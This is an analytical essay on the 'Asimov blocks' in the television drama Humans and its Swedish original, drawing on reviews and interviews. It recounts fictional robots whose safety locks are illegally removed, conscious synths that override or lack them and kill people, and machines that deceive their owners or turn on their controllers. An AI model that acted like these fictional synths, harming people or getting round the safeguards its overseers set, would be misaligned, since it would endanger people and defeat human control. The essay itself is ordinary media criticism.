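# The "Asimov Blocks" in the Television Series Humans

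## The Three Laws, the Swedish original and the world of Humans

*Humans* is a British-American television drama (Channel 4 and AMC, 2015–18) set in a present-day Britain full of lifelike household robots called synths. An Asimov block is the software lock that stops an ordinary synth from harming a person. The series is relevant to built-in safety rules because it puts synths with and without the lock in the same homes, and some of those without it have minds.

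The name comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose story "Runaround" (1942) was the first to set out all Three Laws of Robotics. In order of priority they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

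Asimov credited the laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, and dated them to a conversation in December 1940. Asimov was tired of plots in which a robot turns on its maker. He later argued that any decent tool already meets similar requirements, since it is safe to use, does its job and does not fall apart.

"Runaround" shows how the ranking works. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch some selenium. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell describes how Speedy nears the selenium, meets a toxic gas that could destroy it, retreats, and then turns back because the danger has receded. It ends up going round in circles. A strict ranking would prevent this, since the Second Law outranks the Third, but Asimov treats the laws as pressures of varying strength. The men gave the order casually, and the makers had given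 this expensive model an unusually strong drive to preserve itself, so the two pressures balance at a certain distance from the selenium. One of the men then walks out into the lethal heat where Speedy can see him. Because a human life is now at risk, the First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy comes to rescue him.

Speedy cannot set any of this aside. In the early stories the laws are carefully engineered safeguards; later Asimov made them part of the mathematics of the "positronic" brain, so that nobody could design a working robot without them. A roboticist in his novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks it would take a century to work out a brain on some other basis. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), however, engineers build a few robots with only the first half of the First Law, because the standard models keep rushing in to save workers from harmless doses of radiation. Susan Calvin,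 the robot psychologist in many of the stories, strongly objects, because such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The engineers make this change during manufacture, and no owner in the story pays someone to make it illicitly.

### The Swedish hubots

The back room appears in *Äkta människor* (*Real Humans*), the Swedish series that *Humans* adapts. Lars Lundström created the series for the public broadcaster SVT, which showed twenty episodes between January 2012 and February 2014. People buy its robots, called hubots, as servants, workers, carers and companions.

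Lundström was an unlikely heir to Asimov. He had deliberately kept away from science fiction for fear that it would influence him, he told Fau (2014), in *Human or robot?*, an interview for the news agency AFP in which Asimov does not come up. His team also consulted a robotics researcher in Stockholm and could use none of what they learned. (Roboticists were cool in return: one of them, Raja Chatila, remarked in CNRS Le Journal's *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)* that the series is really about humans.)

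Every legal hubot in the series runs "Asimov" protocols, which keep it docile and prevent it from harming people. The University of Sydney's *Äkta människor (2012-2014) Real Humans* points out that these laws are program code that someone can delete, whereas in Asimov's stories they are built into the robots' circuits. The series depicts an illegal trade in deleting them, carried out by "home-brewers" who mostly make lovers and bodyguards. A small, poorly funded police unit called E-HURB investigates hubot crime.

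People want bodyguards without the safety rule because a bodyguard may have to hurt someone. The reason for removing the rule from a lover is less obvious, and the series uses Rick to explain it.

Rick is a personal-trainer hubot belonging to Therese, who has left her partner Roger because he hits her. In the fourth episode her friend Pilar, who also has a relationship with a hubot, suggests reprogramming Rick, and Therese takes him to a black-market sex shop. Leo Eischer, a fugitive who is working there while he searches for a stolen hubot called Mimi, removes Rick's constraints and enhances his sexual functions. Theme Ontology's *AI safeguards theme*, a fan-compiled database entry, gives the purpose as satisfying Therese's needs better. According to Grangousier's *Real Humans* (2014), a viewers' discussion of the episode on the forum MetaFilter, the changes were also meant to make Rick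 more help if Roger came back, and they do. One viewer in the discussion admired how the actor changed his voice and face as the nice, passive Rick became a dominant one who hits back.

At first Therese's romance with Rick blossoms, though on a shopping trip he begins to show a will of his own. By the eighth episode he has lost his selflessness. Theme Ontology's *Make Haste story* describes how he "began acting like a jerk". Therese regrets the whole thing and switches him off, which upsets him badly. In the next episode she sells him to Silas, a black-market dealer, hoping to win back her son Kevin, who cannot stand the relationship.

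Rick goes further in the second season. Theme Ontology's *Episode 6 story* records that he wants revenge on Roger for the way Roger treated Therese, and in the finale he takes up arms to defend Hub Battle Land, an arena where customers fight hubots, against a raid by young anti-hubot activists. It is hard to attribute this to the deleted protocols alone, because by then Therese has sold him, and a leaked and incomplete piece of software is spreading among hubots like a virus and making some of them violent. The first season shows the effect of the deletion more clearly, and that effect is more modest. Rick becomes a bad boyfriend who can't be trusted to keep his hands to himself, but he doesn't become a killer.

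Rick's modification also has legal consequences. After a club turns their hubots away, Therese and Pilar sue for discrimination, but they drop the case when they learn that the defence will have both hubots checked for illegal changes. A lawyer in the MetaFilter discussion enjoyed the irony that Therese has Rick's basic personality rewritten without asking him just after she finds someone to argue that hubots deserve better. The series leaves open whether Rick is someone who can be wronged by this.

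The series is much clearer about Mimi and her companions. Leo's father, David Eischer, who invented the hubots, wrote a separate code that gives a hubot feelings, desires and goals of its own. Standard hubots process one emotion at a time, while Eischer's code balances several at once. Leo did not use the code on Rick; as a contributor to Grangousier's thread put it, the hubots in the shop got "just the basic 'hacking'". Leo's change to Rick removed a prohibition but did not give him motives of his own, as Eischer's code does. Those motives vary so much that knowing a hubot has the code gives little idea of whether it is safe to be near. Niska murders an elderly couple in the first episode to stop them talking. Gordon reads the Bible and tries going to church. Flash wants a husband and a baby, and steals a baby after learning that the adoption queue is three years long.

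In Asimov's "Runaround", Speedy follows all three rules and is still useless because of how they combine in an odd situation. The rule in the Swedish series is plain enough, and the trouble is who gets to edit it, a problem Asimov seldom wrote about. Safety then depends on police budgets and on the restraint of buyers, who may have good reasons for wanting the rule gone. Those buyers do not carry all the risk, since some of it falls on anyone near Rick. A modified hubot looks like any other, so only an inspection would show what someone has done to it, and Therese can avoid the inspection by dropping her lawsuit.

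Blame also becomes harder to assign. The synopsis of *Äkta människor* from Lundström's agency, Salomonsson, lists responsibility for a hubot's actions among the series' unsettled legal questions. If the protocols could not be changed, the manufacturer would be the obvious party to blame. In Rick's case, Leo, who changed them, and Therese, who asked him to, could also be responsible. Asimov's comparison with tools fits this better than he may have intended, because people remove the guards from power saws, usually when the guards get in their way.

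### Synths, the Hawkinses and the Elsters

The British production company Kudos won the remake rights and took them to the screenwriters Sam Vincent and Jonathan Brackley. *Humans* ran for three series of eight episodes, from 14 June 2015 to 5 July 2018, and Channel 4 cancelled it the following year. "We stole all the good bits", Brackley said of the original in Gizmodo's *In AMC’s New Android Show Humans, People Are the Real Monsters*. The writers kept the domestic setting and most of the characters' initial situations, but developed the characters differently. They also kept the premise that only the robots have changed. Cars and phones are those of 2015, so the writers called the setting a "parallel present" in an interview with Den of Geek, titled *Humans*. They also named the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as their most useful reading in that interview.

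Millions of synths clean houses, look after the elderly and do menial jobs. Each has a primary user, the person or organisation whose orders and settings it follows first. Ordinary synths "don't think or feel", Vincent said in Channel 4's *Interview with Sam Vincent and Jon Brackley, writers of Humans*, which explains the word "block".

Vincent explained this on a 2015 press call, transcribed in Eclipse Magazine's *AMC’s Human’s Jonathan Brackley and Sam Vincent Talk Creating An alternate Present!* The writers had gone back to Asimov's robot stories, and Vincent said that Asimov "owns this territory". The mention of "Asimovian blocks" at the end of the first episode was a direct homage. But he reasoned that laws are for conscious people, because following a law means being able to break it. An everyday synth has no such choice, so it has a block, a piece of programming that "cannot be contravened".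 Asimov's word "law" had covered both ideas. Separating them raises an awkward question about any synth that becomes conscious, since by Vincent's reasoning a block is the wrong kind of thing to govern it.

When a journalist asked whether the Three Laws were enough, Vincent said probably not. He and Brackley had talked for hours about cases such as a crane about to drop its bricks on a stranger. They asked whether a passing synth must save the stranger or only make sure that its owner is all right, and whether a synth must save a dog from a truck if the rescue would wreck the synth. They decided that the real rules would be long, legalistic and endlessly customisable, and for comic effect they had Anita, the synth at the centre of the first episode, recite chunks of them. A speaker on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) made a similar point about people, whose legal systems contain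 far more than three laws and who also rely on instinct and emotion.

The two writers did not quite agree about violence. Brackley said flatly that an owner cannot order a synth to hurt someone, because synths can't hurt humans. Vincent imagined a system that weighs probabilities and strongly favours passive steps such as calling for help. He thought its data probably included a situation extreme enough for a synth to use force on a person. Both accounts can be true of the same software only if the block that nobody can contravene has exceptions written into it.

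The series follows the Hawkins family. Joe is harried and short of help, so he buys a synth without consulting his wife Laura, a lawyer who does not want one in the house. Their daughter Mattie, seventeen and a gifted hacker, thinks synths have already made her future career pointless. Her teenage brother Toby is infatuated with the synth, and eight-year-old Sophie likes her and names her Anita. Elsewhere, George Millican, a retired researcher who helped develop the synths, clings to his failing old carer synth, Odi.

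Millican's former colleague David Elster is the counterpart of David Eischer. He built a handful of conscious synths, who think, feel and choose for themselves. Gizmodo's *If Isaac Asimov Were Alive, Humans Would Be His Favorite TV Show* explained after the first episode that they can ignore the Asimov blocks. Elster made them as a family. Mia was to look after his son Leo, and Niska, Max and Fred were to be Leo's siblings. Karen, whom he made to replace his dead wife, now passes as human and works as a detective inspector. Leo is part machine himself, because his father repaired his brain with synth components after a childhood accident nearly killed him. Elster also left behind a program, the consciousness code, that can make an ordinary synth conscious.

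As the story opens, thieves have taken Mia, Niska and Fred and sold them, and Leo and Max are trying to find them. Edwin Hobb, an artificial intelligence researcher working quietly for the government, is also looking for them. The Hawkinses' synth is Mia. Someone has overlaid her mind with new software, and Joe bought her as a new synth.

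## Series one (2015): what the blocks prevent and who is free of them

Near the end of the first episode, Mattie Hawkins watches a television interview with a scientist, Dr Dae-Sun, who assures the interviewer that synths cannot harm people because they have Asimov blocks in their programming. Movie Mistakes, a film and television trivia site, lists the line as a nod to Asimov. Dae-Sun also doubts that anyone could build a synth that thinks or feels, arguing that nobody understands human emotion well enough to copy it and that nobody would know whether the copy had worked. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair (2018), in *Robots as Imagined in the Television Series Humans*, finds this ironic in a series about such synths.

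Viewers already know that the doubt about conscious synths is misplaced. The promise about harm is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as harm and what counts as a synth causing it. It is also narrower than Asimov's First Law, which covers harm through inaction too.

### Odi, Vera and Simon

Odi has already hurt someone before the interview airs. George Millican takes him to a supermarket, where he malfunctions and keeps dropping glass bottles. Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 1 Recap* (2018) describes how he hits a shop worker when she tries to stop him. The police want George to have him recycled that day, but a detective, Pete Drummond, takes pity and lets George take him home.

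Gizmodo treated the blow that hurt the woman in the shop as an accident of the kind any machine can cause. That seems right, because nobody had tampered with Odi's block and he had not chosen to hit anyone, so there was no harmful choice for the block to stop. A software rule that governs what a synth sets out to do can't do much about an arm that has stopped responding to instructions.

Odi's next accident, in the third episode, is worse. George has him drive the two of them into the country and mentions on the way that he would like an ice cream. Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 3 Recap* (2018) explains that Odi thinks he should fetch it at once. He tries to get out of the car without stopping it, and they hit a tree. This time Odi acts on purpose, but only to get the ice cream. To avoid harming George he would have to foresee the crash, and he is too badly damaged to do so.

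Vera tries to prevent that drive. She is the new medical model the state has sent to replace Odi, and her primary user is the health authority, so George's wishes come second. She manages his medication and tells him when to exercise. To get away from her, he locks her in a room. She tears off the doorknob, comes outside and tells him that his actions are highly unsafe, just as he and Odi pull away. On her blog Pelican Crossing (2015), Wendy Grossman described the state's home carers as "part nurse, part companion, part jailer".

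Vera's block is working and unaltered, but it does not stop her from taking away George's say over his own day. If harm means bodily injury, she is one of the best-behaved synths in the series, and the crash shows that she was right about the car. A fuller version of Asimov's rule, which also forbids a robot to stand by while a person endangers himself, would not help George either, because it would give Vera every reason to keep him indoors. Having helped to develop the synths, George is poorly placed to object to their design.

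Simon, the synth who helps Pete's disabled wife, Jill, with her physical therapy, is a case of tampering. In the third episode, Jill becomes aroused as he stands behind her and helps her knead bread dough. She later has him altered, and he then won't stop when she wants him to. American viewers did not see how this ended, and The A.V. Club's review of "Episode 8" referred curious readers to the British cut of the sixth episode.

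It is less clear what the alteration did to Simon's block. The alteration may have disabled it, as Leo's work on Rick did in the Swedish series. But when the police chief asks Karen whether a modification could explain a synth killing a man, she says that none they have seen would do it and that someone would have to bypass the Asimov blocks. Illegal modifications are common enough that Laura looks up how to test for them, and the most popular one makes a synth seem to feel pain. So the usual modifications apparently leave the block intact. If Simon had one of these, his block was working the whole time and did not classify what he was doing to Jill as harm.

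### Do the conscious synths have blocks at all?

Karen is investigating a killing that Niska committed, and she knows more than she lets on because she is a conscious synth herself. Her chief isn't interested and decides that the death was an accident during a sex game with an illegally modified synth. Hobb, who is behind this version, tells Pete that it is an isolated incident and that a panic would do no good when people depend on their synths. So the public keeps hearing what Dae-Sun told them, partly because the people who know better are keeping quiet.

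The conscious synths can hurt people, but reviewers disagree on why. Gizmodo described them as ignoring their blocks, which implies that the blocks are still there. *The Cruelty of the First Law of Robotics* (Thompson, 2015), a blog essay on the finale, describes Hobb as putting the relevant code back into Fred, which suggests that it was missing. TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, does not settle whether the blocks are ignored or missing. It cites them as a reason why a synth could not kill, then lists the conscious synths as quite capable of killing.

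These synths' behaviour does not show whether they are overriding a block or never had one. In the second episode, Leo attacks Silas, the black-market programmer who wiped Mia's memory. Max has to stand by with a polite synth smile to avoid giving himself away, but then he joins in. The A.V. Club singled out the actor's struggle to hold that smile and saw the moment as proof to Silas that some synths can hurt people, though Max would look the same to Silas in either case.

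The blocks are probably missing rather than ignored, because Sam Vincent uses "block" to mean something a synth cannot ignore.

Elster modelled Karen on his wife, who had killed herself, and according to TV Tropes he built Karen so that she cannot do the same, though she wants to die. So a conscious synth can have a lock that it cannot ignore. Elster evidently had no objection in principle to locking a conscious mind, but he apparently did not use a lock to protect other people from his creations.

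"Apparently" is needed because the first series never shows how he did it. He may have left the block out or removed it later. Hobb insists that the conscious synths are physically no different from other synths, so the difference must be in their software. The software laid over Mia's mind presumably includes a block, but it is unclear how much of it governs her when her own mind surfaces.

### Niska, Mia and Elster's advice

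Niska hides what she is in the brothel where Leo has temporarily left her, since an early escape would put the whole group at risk. In the second episode, an elderly client arrives who seems nervous and harmless. According to Gizmodo, he wants her to act out the rape of a child and gets angry when she refuses. She crushes his throat and uses the remaining warmth of his body to trigger the door. On her way out, she holds a knife to the madam and cuts the anti-theft chip from her own neck.

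Niska had broken a rule before she touched the client, by refusing an order that an ordinary synth would have obeyed. A block would have stopped her from killing him, but it would also have stopped her from leaving the room.

In the next episode she buys coloured contact lenses, passes for human and goes home with a man she meets in a bar. He tries to get to know her, which surprises her, since she is only interested in sex. In his bathroom she finds hair ties and concludes that he is cheating on another woman. She picks out a large kitchen knife. Then she finds him tidying away soft toys and learns that they and the hair ties belong to his daughter. She slips out while he is distracted.

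Critics reacted very differently to this. PopOptiq called it a positive step that she did not kill him and looked forward to seeing her learn about human behaviour. Metawitches found it frightening, and exactly what people in the series had feared. The second reaction is easier to defend. Niska suspected the man of infidelity and spares him because he turns out to be innocent. She has a conscience of a sort, but at this stage she alarmingly considers death a fitting penalty for infidelity, and he lives because she happened to look into the right room in time.

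She then goes to a smash club, where people batter synths for entertainment. Some of the synths are too badly damaged to save, and she ends their suffering. The Asimov blocks do not prevent people from battering synths, because they protect only humans.

Karen thinks that conscious synths are a mistake and tries to shoot Niska, but George, who had been sheltering Niska, gets in the way and dies. His death gives Niska a strong reason for revenge. Karen, who cannot kill herself, would be glad to die, but Niska refuses to kill her. Niska also comes to admit that she did wrong. TV Tropes later contrasts her with another synth who kills and shows no regret.

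None of this makes her entirely safe. She improves over the series, but she kills one man and comes close to killing another. She does come to weigh what people have done and what she has done herself, which an ordinary synth with a working block never needs to do.

Elster seems to have hoped for something like this. The third episode, the one with the knife, briefly shows a copy of Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* that he had given Niska. He had inscribed it with her name, his love and the words "Primum non nocere", Latin for "first, do no harm", a maxim taught to doctors. Wicclair wonders whether the series is suggesting the maxim as a guide for designing and using robots. It may be, but Elster addressed it to Niska. He could have written a block into her software but gave her advice instead, which makes sense only if he thought she could choose whether to follow it. The series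 also strongly implies that he sexually abused her, which would mean that he had violated the maxim himself.

With Mia, he relied on character. Even after Silas has wiped her memory of looking after Leo, she has flashes of swimming up through deep water with a child in her arms. As Anita, she becomes devoted to Sophie. Metawitches suggests that she is transferring to Sophie the duty she can no longer remember. When Toby cycles into the path of a van, Anita leaps out of the family car and takes the impact.

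An ordinary synth might also have carried out the rescue, so it may not be due to Mia's nature. When Joe asks Anita whether she can lie, she says no, unless someone's life is in danger and a lie is more likely than the truth to keep them from harm. Her answer sounds like standard programming, and programming that lets a synth lie to save a life could well make it step in front of a van for the same reason.

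Mia also hurts someone. In the first episode she burns Laura with a hot pan, ostensibly because she was putting Sophie's safety first. Metawitches thought that a robot should have seen the collision coming and that there was something odd in how she watched Laura. Gizmodo put "accidentally" in quotation marks. Elster made Mia to put a child first, which mainly benefits the child. Laura is not reassured when Mia, as Anita, tells her that she will always keep Sophie safe.

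### Hobb and Fred

Fred spends most of the series as Hobb's prisoner. He starts out without a working Asimov block. Wherever I Look noted after the seventh episode that he had killed and shot Hobb. In the eighth, Hobb holds all the conscious synths except Karen, and Hobb's government superiors arrive to find out what he is doing.

Hobb has changed his mind about what to do with conscious machines. In the first episode he warned the synth manufacturers that if Elster could make a few synths conscious, someone could make all of them conscious, and they would not want to remain slaves. Now he sees them as a product. "People don't just want to be served", he says. "They want to be loved." Ordinary synths cannot love anyone, and conscious ones may walk out, as Niska did. Hobb wants to build on Elster's work to make machines that feel as Fred does but obey as ordinary synths do.

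Hobb has already altered Fred's root code, the basic layer of his software, and uses him for the demonstration. He unties Fred, taunts him and dares him to squeeze his throat. Fred lunges and gets his hands around Hobb's neck, but he cannot squeeze, and his face shows the strain. Fred replies that a mind with feelings but no freedom is a slave's. The superiors approve the plan despite an obvious flaw in the sales pitch, which is that the alteration has not stopped Fred from hating his new master.

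Critics explain the hands in two ways. Thompson thinks Hobb has restored the code that makes it impossible to harm a human. Angelica Jade Bastién thought Hobb had made himself Fred's primary user, so that Hobb's needs override Fred's will (*Humans Finale Recap*, 2015). The Geekiary's *Humans 1×08 Review* similarly says that the machines Hobb is planning would completely obey their primary users.

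Obedience alone does not easily explain why Fred doesn't squeeze when Hobb dares him to. If Fred must do what Hobb tells him, he should squeeze, especially since he wants to.

Perhaps a taunt is not an order, but synths in this series are bad at telling orders from other remarks. Odi nearly kills George over a remark about ice cream. When a caseworker boasts that Vera can take blood pressure with a finger, Vera reaches for George, as a line in IMDb's quotations from the first episode shows. Fred is much cleverer than either of them and would recognize a taunt, but the code Hobb added might still treat it as an order. If the dare did count as an order, something that ranks above obedience stopped Fred, just as Asimov's First Law outranks his Second.

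A rule against harming humans can't be the only change Hobb made to Fred, though. Hobb also orders Fred not to tell his siblings that they are about to die. The rule would leave Fred free to warn them, so the order is useful to Hobb only if Fred now has to obey him. Most likely, Hobb both stopped Fred from harming humans and made him obedient, and each critic noticed one of these changes.

Fred's attack on Leo complicates the harm rule, because a general rule against harming humans should have prevented it. Laura threatens to expose the existence of conscious synths by releasing Leo's recorded memories to the press, and Hobb lets the family go, knowing that he can track them through Fred. They hide in an abandoned church. Toby notices that Fred is behaving strangely, and when Leo confronts him, Fred, against his own will, brutally twists Leo's arm.

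Leo is part machine, so the software may not classify him as human. It may instead allow force short of serious injury, or it may just be badly made, since the alteration is crude. Or the rule may protect only Hobb, who never tested it on anyone else. This last explanation needs the fewest assumptions, and it would make Fred's lock much narrower than the block in an ordinary synth. The lock would protect his owner, while everyone else's safety would depend on the owner's orders.

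Fred cannot ignore whatever Hobb has put in him. He is as conscious as ever, knows what Hobb has done and loathes it, but his hands still stop. This is strong evidence against the idea that conscious synths have blocks and ignore them, unless Hobb's crude work is stronger than the factory's. Fred's siblings cannot remove Hobb's work either. With Karen's reluctant help, they link their minds and recover Elster's consciousness code, which brings back Max, who had suffered brain damage, but does not free Fred. He tells them to go without him. They have already switched him off once so that Hobb could not use him to find them, and they leave him in the church under a blanket.

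## Series two and three (2016–18): conscious synths without blocks

At the end of series one, the Elster synths decide not to release the consciousness code and leave it with Laura Hawkins for safekeeping, but Niska secretly keeps a copy. When series two opens, she is in Berlin, passing for human and in love with a woman called Astrid. After some hesitation, she releases the code over the global synth network, and synths around the world start waking one at a time, at random. Den of Geek's *Humans series 1 and 2 recap* explains that Elster had designed the code to spread slowly so that the chaos would not overwhelm everyone.

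The newly awakened synths, unlike Elster's own creations, are ordinary machines that people bought and put to work, in some cases brutally, and nobody has taught them anything about right and wrong.

### What waking does to a block

Series two and three apparently never explain what happens to an Asimov block when a synth wakes. Neither Den of Geek's recap nor Channel 4's *Humans Series Three Synopsis* mentions the blocks. In *The Problem With Synths*, written in June 2018 when series three was nearly over, Willmetts was still unsure whether the awakened synths followed Asimov's laws. Willmetts assumed their programming kept them from fighting back, and was puzzled that they didn't at least run away.

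Some conscious synths may have chosen not to fight. In the first episode of series three, a mob closes in on Flash, the partner of the pacifist Max, and she tells her companion to stay calm. The mob kills them both. Hester, an industrial synth who wakes in series two, tortures a man soon afterwards, so the block must stop working when a synth wakes.

Karen's story is the nearest thing to an explanation. Elster had programmed her never to put herself in harm's way. In series two she tries to run down her own power and then sets out to drive into the sea. In series three she reveals to a hostile crowd that she is a synth so that Sam, the synth child she has adopted, can get away, and she dies for it. Sam Vincent said in AMC's *(SPOILERS) HUMANS Q&A* that the writers wanted her to "transcend that limitation". In 2015 he had said that a block could not be contravened. If a conscious synth with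 a strong enough reason can override a lock, awakened synths may still have their blocks and no longer be bound by them. That weakens the case that Niska and her siblings never had any. (Den of Geek's recap also has Fred overriding his programming and electrocuting Hobb, which is hard to square with the way his hands stopped at Hobb's throat.)

### Niska asks for a trial

Niska wants to be tried as a human would be for killing the client in the brothel, so she leaves Astrid, returns to England and asks Laura to defend her. A court would assume that she could have acted otherwise, and it would have to hear why she didn't.

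According to the A.V. Club's *Humans prepares to debate the measure of a woman*, she must first prove to an independent inspector that she is conscious. If she does, she gets a fair trial; otherwise, the state incinerates her like any other synth that has killed someone.

The testers show Niska pictures of babies and other pretty things while a technician watches for a response. The A.V. Club pointed out that her open impatience ought to have counted as emotion, but the government's lawyer, Neha Patel, doesn't notice it. Laura complains that the testers are looking for human reactions in a machine and suggests playing music. In Farnor's (2016) account in *UK TV review*, one track reminds Niska of a club in Berlin. Viewers see the memory, but the testers change the track before anything shows on her face. She tells them that the client was going to rape her and that she was frightened, but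 she says it so evenly that they don't believe her.

Laura then brings in Astrid, who did not know that Niska was a synth and decides that she loves her anyway. This impresses the inspectors less than it does viewers. Den of Geek's *Humans series 2 episode 4 review* observed that Astrid's certainty shows only how Niska affects other people, while the test concerned what Niska feels. Niska fails the test. A synth then threatens Laura to make her drop the case, and Niska escapes after concluding that the government never meant to give her a trial.

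The law restrains Niska only while she expects something from it. She was willing to be punished as a person, but the state preferred to keep the option of destroying her as a faulty appliance.

According to the same Den of Geek review, that episode revealed that ordinary synths can harm people, contrary to their core programming. Joe Hawkins learns that synths at his firm arranged his redundancy among themselves, without including a human. But losing a job is not a bodily injury, and someone could have altered the synth who threatened Laura, so neither case shows that a factory block failed.

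### Hester and Niska

Leo and Max rescue Hester from a group that is rounding up awakened synths, and they take one of its guards prisoner. Hester covers the guard's nose and mouth and says she will let him breathe if he tells her why people hurt synths. He tells her that his employer is holding the others in a place called the Silo, and she asks whether that information wasn't worth a moment of his pain. Max tells her that hurting him was wrong. According to Kinolab's *Synths Wake Up*, she answers that she was defending other synths and that humans had tortured her. When Max lets the guard go, Hester chases the man into the woods and drowns him in a puddle. She reasons that if the others are right about her, "then I should feel guilt for this". She later kills three more people.

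Like Hester, Niska suffered abuse, killed, and at first regarded humans as enemies. Frame Rated attributed the difference between them to upbringing, because Elster raised his synths as a family, while Hester became conscious with no experience or moral compass. This can't be the whole explanation, since Elster's upbringing of Niska, which seems to have included sexual abuse, did not stop her from killing.

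Emily Berrington, who plays Niska, told AMC that George Millican, the Hawkins family and Astrid showed Niska that people do not divide neatly into good and bad. Wherever I Look argued that Laura mattered more than Astrid because Laura knew the worst about Niska and still defended her.

Hester has no one like Laura. Max lectures her. Leo disapproves of the torture but uses what she learns from it, and later sleeps with her. In the series two finale, she takes Laura hostage and demands the consciousness code. Leo's attempt to talk her down works until she realises he is lying, and she then stabs him in the back of the head. The scene suggests that honest people might have reached her, given time. The A.V. Club raised another possibility early in the series, that she is a sociopath and that consciousness does not bring compassion.

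Niska's restraint has limits too. She later kills Hester, and in series three she kills Laurence, the bomber who injured Astrid. Both victims are synths, so her acquired conscience protects much the same people as an Asimov block does.

### Qualia's chips

The guard works for Qualia, a technology company that wants to learn how to move a mind into a synth. Qualia puts a chip in the head of each awakened synth it captures. Mia and Hester let Qualia capture them so that they can free the others, and they receive chips too. The two notice the implants and take them for tracking devices, according to The A.V. Club's *The hard edge of change comes to Humans*. When they lead the prisoners out, a forcefield around the building sets off the chips and destroys most of the escaping synths' minds before Mia can shut the forcefield down.

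Unlike a block, the chip responds only to a synth's location, regardless of what she has done or intends to do, and it can only kill her. The synths who die at the fence had hurt nobody in the escape, while Hester kills a Qualia scientist and then the detective Pete Drummond with a chip in her head.

The chip stops Hester only once, when Mia triggers both Hester's chip and her own after Hester stabs Leo, wiping out both synths. Niska arrives too late to prevent this and persuades Mattie Hawkins to release the consciousness code in the hope of bringing Mia back. Mattie has by then rewritten the code to wake every synth at once. It restores Mia but also Hester, whom Niska then kills.

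### Day Zero

The code wakes almost 500 million synths. Series three begins on the first anniversary of Day Zero, as the event is now known, with a public commemoration of the humans who died. Rayner's *'Humans' Season 3, Episode 1 Premier Recap* gives an estimate of 110,000 human deaths. Lucy Carless, who plays Mattie, spoke of "hundreds of thousands" in Geektown's *We interview Humans star Lucy Carless about Mattie* (2018), but Channel 4 and the writers both give a figure just over 100,000. More than 100 million synths also died, or roughly one in five, according to Sci-Fi Bulletin.

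Most of the human deaths seem to have been accidents. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 1 review* describes a news montage that shows planes with synth pilots falling from the sky and factories with synth workers burning. What's on TV's *The Synths are fighting for their rights as Humans returns…* (2018) adds car crashes and abandoned chemical plants, and explains that the synths had suddenly stopped doing their jobs. In GamesRadar's *Humans season 3 promises big changes and a big body count*, the co-creator Jonathan Brackley called the synths "inadvertently responsible" and "not directly at fault".

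Gizmodo's *Humans Explores What Happens When Your Toaster Gains Sentience* disagrees, attributing some of the deaths to "angry bots". It gives no example, though a few such killings would be unsurprising when people had treated so many synths as badly as they treated Hester. Such killings can't have been common. Even if a different synth had killed each of the 110,000 people, only about one synth in 4,500 would have killed anyone. The true share must be much smaller, because a single synth pilot who stops flying can kill hundreds.

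Day Zero is poor evidence that synths become dangerous without their blocks. A pilot who becomes conscious in mid-flight and lets go of the controls attacks nobody, so a rule against attacking people would not have kept the plane in the air. Asimov's ban on harm through inaction might have, if the pilot still obeyed it. The disaster is better evidence of how much work people had left to machines that had never had a choice about doing it. It also shows that Elster was right to be cautious, because his slower code would have given airlines and factories some warning, and they could have put people back in the most dangerous jobs.

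### Orange eyes

Manufacturers respond with a new model that cannot become conscious, which they advertise as "100% safe". Its eyes are orange instead of green. In AMC's *HUMANS Q&A*, Brackley reasoned that conscious synths wouldn't want their old jobs, so the economy would crash and scientists would rush to build replacements. Vincent compared this to the Samsung phone that kept blowing up, saying that people depend on the technology, so the maker brings out a new version.

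In series one, "safe" meant having an Asimov block. After Day Zero, everyone can see that a block is reliable only in a synth without a mind, so not having a mind becomes the selling point. Odi, whom Mattie makes conscious in series two, can't find a purpose in his new life and chooses to give up his mind by restoring his factory settings.

The government gives Laura an orange-eyed synth named Stanley for housework and protection. She does not want him in the house at first, but comes to find him as useful as Anita used to be, especially because he can tell when someone is lying. In the sixth episode he defends Mattie from an attacker so angrily that Laura realises he is conscious.

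The new model's immunity may have failed, but Stanley is more likely an awakened synth in disguise. Wherever I Look noted that the consciousness code had stopped working on new synths and that nobody knew how to fix it. Eye colour is also easy to fake, as Niska has shown with contact lenses. It is therefore no more reliable for identifying the safe model than appearance is for identifying a modified hubot in the Swedish series.

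He is also working for a terrorist who has ordered him to kill the Hawkinses. No block stops him, but he has lived with the family and evidently decides not to kill them. He later turns on the terrorist.

### The Railyard and Operation Basswood

Britain confines most of its green-eyed synths to containment areas. Max leads more than five hundred of them in one called the Railyard, where the government cuts the power they need to stay alive. He urges patience and forgiveness. In Sci-Fi Bulletin's report on the series three launch, Gemma Chan, who plays Mia, says her character no longer knows whether to work within the law or turn to civil disobedience. Mia eventually rents a flat among hostile neighbours and marches to Westminster to ask for a seat on the Dryden Commission, which is deciding what to do with the synths.

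Agnes thinks Max is weak. Before she woke, she was a clown at children's parties, and she woke inside a chest where her owner had locked her. When armed police raid the Railyard, she refuses to kneel, and Max forces her down to stop the police from shooting everyone. After she tries to assassinate the visiting commissioners, he locks her in a shipping container, although she is terrified of the dark and of confined spaces. By then he no longer relies on persuasion. He has also shut out refugee synths, whom Agnes later finds dead.

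The visit otherwise goes well, and the Commission introduces a £300 fine for damaging a conscious synth. Although the fine is small for hurting a person, Max is delighted and opens the gates. His trusted adviser, Anatole, is secretly the terrorist leader who gave Stanley his orders. Anatole worships Elster as a creator and does not want peace with humans. He releases Agnes, who blows herself up at a Day Zero memorial.

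Max's example had held back nearly all of the Railyard's synths, but one synth who didn't follow it was enough to undo his work. Max eventually kills Anatole himself. Vincent told AMC that Max abhors violence but saw no other way to protect the synths in his care.

The bombing gives the Commission its reason to start Operation Basswood. The plan is to disable most synths with power surges through their chargers, then let anti-synth gangs destroy the rest. Like Qualia's chips, it does not distinguish between Agnes and the synths who have never hurt anyone. One of its architects is Neil Sommer, a scientist whose baby died on Day Zero. After growing close to Laura and meeting the Railyard's synths, he tells her the details, which she reveals live on the BBC.

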